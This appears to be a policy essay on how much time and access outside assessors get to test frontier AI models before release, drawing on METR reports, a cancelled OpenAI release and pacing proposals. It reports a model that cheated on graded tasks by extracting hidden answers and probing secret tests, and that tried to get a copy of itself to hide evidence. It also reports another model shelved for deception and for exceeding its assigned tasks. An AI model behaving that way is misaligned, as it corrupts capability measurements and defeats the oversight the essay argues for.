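The late assessment left OpenAI time to act, but the institute never got to check whether the repair worked. Transformer doesn't explain what prevented the check, and an extra week might not have helped if the obstacle was technical. But if six hours were enough to break the first version, the public would probably have learned a lot from a second attempt lasting a few days. Before the first assessment begins, a developer could promise assessors time for a second. Without that promise, an assessor who starts a month earlier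 may still see only the faulty version.

Some late tests leave much more time to act. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and Anthropic released the model on November 9, nearly seven weeks later. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Neither finding required a fix, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would have used the time if METR had found a problem. METR had also tested an early snapshot, which is the usual drawback of finishing so far ahead of a release.

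### Too little access

METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5, which was released on September 22, 2026. METR used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested Opus 5.5's judgment of conceptual arguments. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it.

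METR wanted to know whether the new model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Good tests can help answer the first question, but the second is about what happened inside the company over the previous months, which no one can learn by prompting the model through an API. METR called its evaluation preliminary and didn't try to assess whether the model had good or bad intentions.

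Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". Six weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

These statements don't flatly contradict each other, because METR attributed only part of the speedup to AI. But METR could not have learned much about the company's pace from ten days with the model, so "consistent" was weak support.

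For its report on Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, METR (2026) again had ten business days, this time with access to the model's visible reasoning. It used its own tests only to supplement what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on the company's research. METR was probably right to give this material more weight than a handful of tests, but that meant relying mostly on scores the developer had produced.

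An extra month of API access would have given METR more results of the same kind in both cases. Assessors need access to a company's records and staff to find out how fast it is working, which the embedded arrangements are meant to provide.

Testing earlier can reduce what an assessor may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with assessors. The contracts treat the output of any unreleased model, including individual snapshots, as confidential. An assessor who found a fault in a March checkpoint would therefore still need OpenAI's approval to describe it after the finished model came out in May. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that assessors can publish freely when they run their own tests on the released model. An assessor who mainly wants to inform the public therefore has a decent reason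 to prefer the later version.

### Tests that no longer measure the model

A test can set an upper limit on a model's abilities only if the model fails enough of it. In June 2026, METR briefly examined Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find such a limit. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, though it had weaknesses, such as sometimes misreading subtle instructions. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit, and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

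Another month with the same 38 tasks would not have let METR rule out the possibility that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR judged that the model likely could not, based partly on the tests and partly on the general trend in AI progress and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reported later that month, is the clearest example of a late test that failed despite good conditions. METR had the final checkpoint, so there was no doubt that it had tested the right version. It also had what OpenAI called a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw chain of thought. METR used its standard set of software tasks, which usually produces an estimate of a model's time horizon.

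The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. METR's estimate therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
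|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these three treatments a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures may make it look too weak. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting range runs from about a day and a half of work to several years.

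More time might have helped slightly. METR noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so with a few more weeks it could have rewritten some tasks and rerun them. But an assessor can do that work before it gets access to a new model. Starting earlier on GPT-5.6 Sol would mostly have meant running the same faulty tasks on an older checkpoint.

METR still reached a conclusion, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. That is plausible, but as with the Claude models, METR had to rely on the developer for part of the evidence. As their own tests get weaker, outside assessors will probably depend more on developers, which makes access to company data more important.

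METR also found it reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see. OpenAI had monitored its own use of the model and told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably catch something worse. That argument is reasonable for this model but may not hold for the next one. A later model that misbehaves less often might be better behaved or just better at hiding, and METR thought assessors could not tell which from an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

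OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The best evidence that time is not the main problem comes from models already on the market. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure". No release date limits how long an assessor can spend on a public model, so if these abilities are getting harder to measure even there, a longer period before release won't solve the problem.

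### When a late finding stops a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Exceeding instructions is especially worrying in a model that people would leave to work by itself.

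OpenAI ran the tests in these reports itself. The case shows that a finding shortly before a planned launch can still change the outcome, but not that an outsider's finding would have done so. OpenAI's staff could examine the model for as long as they had it, and their results went to people who could cancel the launch, while an outside assessor with ten days and an API has neither advantage.

Cancelling was also easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so customers had something new to use in the meantime. By November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026). A small company that depended on one model for a year's revenue would find the same decision far harder, whoever had done the testing.

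Cancelling a release also does not undo anything the model has already done inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe whether a model was "in the company" or with users. A test in late September may already be late for ensuring safety inside the company, though OpenAI's review before staff use should help to close that gap.

OpenAI had slowed an earlier release over its own findings. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, after internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattacks. Without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It launched the model the following month. Outside assessors often end up just as uncertain,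 and a developer could agree in advance to respond to an inconclusive outside result the same way.

Outside assessors have influenced a developer's experiments at a fairly late stage by reviewing its methods. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters anyone can download, it tested whether a malicious person could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI ran the experiments itself because few organizations outside the large AI companies had the equipment. It then shared the results and methods with outside assessors over several weeks, and their recommendations changed the final version of the experiments. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected others.

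This is good evidence, although the account is OpenAI's own, that an outside review shortly before release can lead to changes if it starts while the developer is still running its experiments. The stakes were unusually high because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The assessors' recommendations improved the tests, but it is less clear whether they made the models safer.

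Apollo's advice on the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 is the closest outside equivalent to the Astra decision, and it came while Anthropic was still training the model. Outside assessors can recommend that a developer delay a release, but in none of these cases could they require it. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, argued that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, should decide whether a model is safe to release. His argument is broader than timing, but it affects timing because when assessors can't delay a release, they have time to act only if the developer allows it.

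### Rules and proposals on time

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can go without outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The people who carry out evaluations should have enough time, access and information to do the work competently.

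The condition about searching early is useful because a company can't meet it by sending out invitations the week before a launch. It is harder to judge how much time is enough. Two weeks may be plenty to rerun familiar tests on a slightly improved model, but far too short to investigate a new kind of behavior. A company that sets its own release date also has an obvious reason to decide that two weeks is enough.

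Anthropic's own practice didn't change immediately after its chief executive called for a slower pace. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as the company's first release since that call. METR had ten business days to examine the model, the same as for Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. Anthropic may well have arranged the access before the call, so this is weak evidence of its later intentions.

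Amodei's proposals in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) go further. Besides mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders, Amodei wants developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but does not support a general pause.

Ten business days is two calendar weeks, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be roughly four to six times as long. That is enough time for assessors to find a fault, the developer to correct it, and the assessors to test the corrected version. The wait also applies to a use inside the company, which a rule about public release would not cover. During the wait, though, staff might use the model for other work, some of which could also be dangerous.

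The plan depends on somebody deciding which models are "much stronger". Test scores may not show this, since METR could not set an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 or get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developer has an interest in calling a large improvement a small one. It would be safer to require the wait by default for any new model trained with substantially more computing power, and to let the developer argue for an exception.

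A longer wait also doesn't guarantee assessors access, which the law would have to require separately. If a developer spends the first 45 of 60 days negotiating over which records to share, the assessors again have about ten business days. The wait should therefore start once the assessors have a working copy of the model and the records they need, and it should restart, perhaps for a shorter period, if the developer changes the model in response to their findings.
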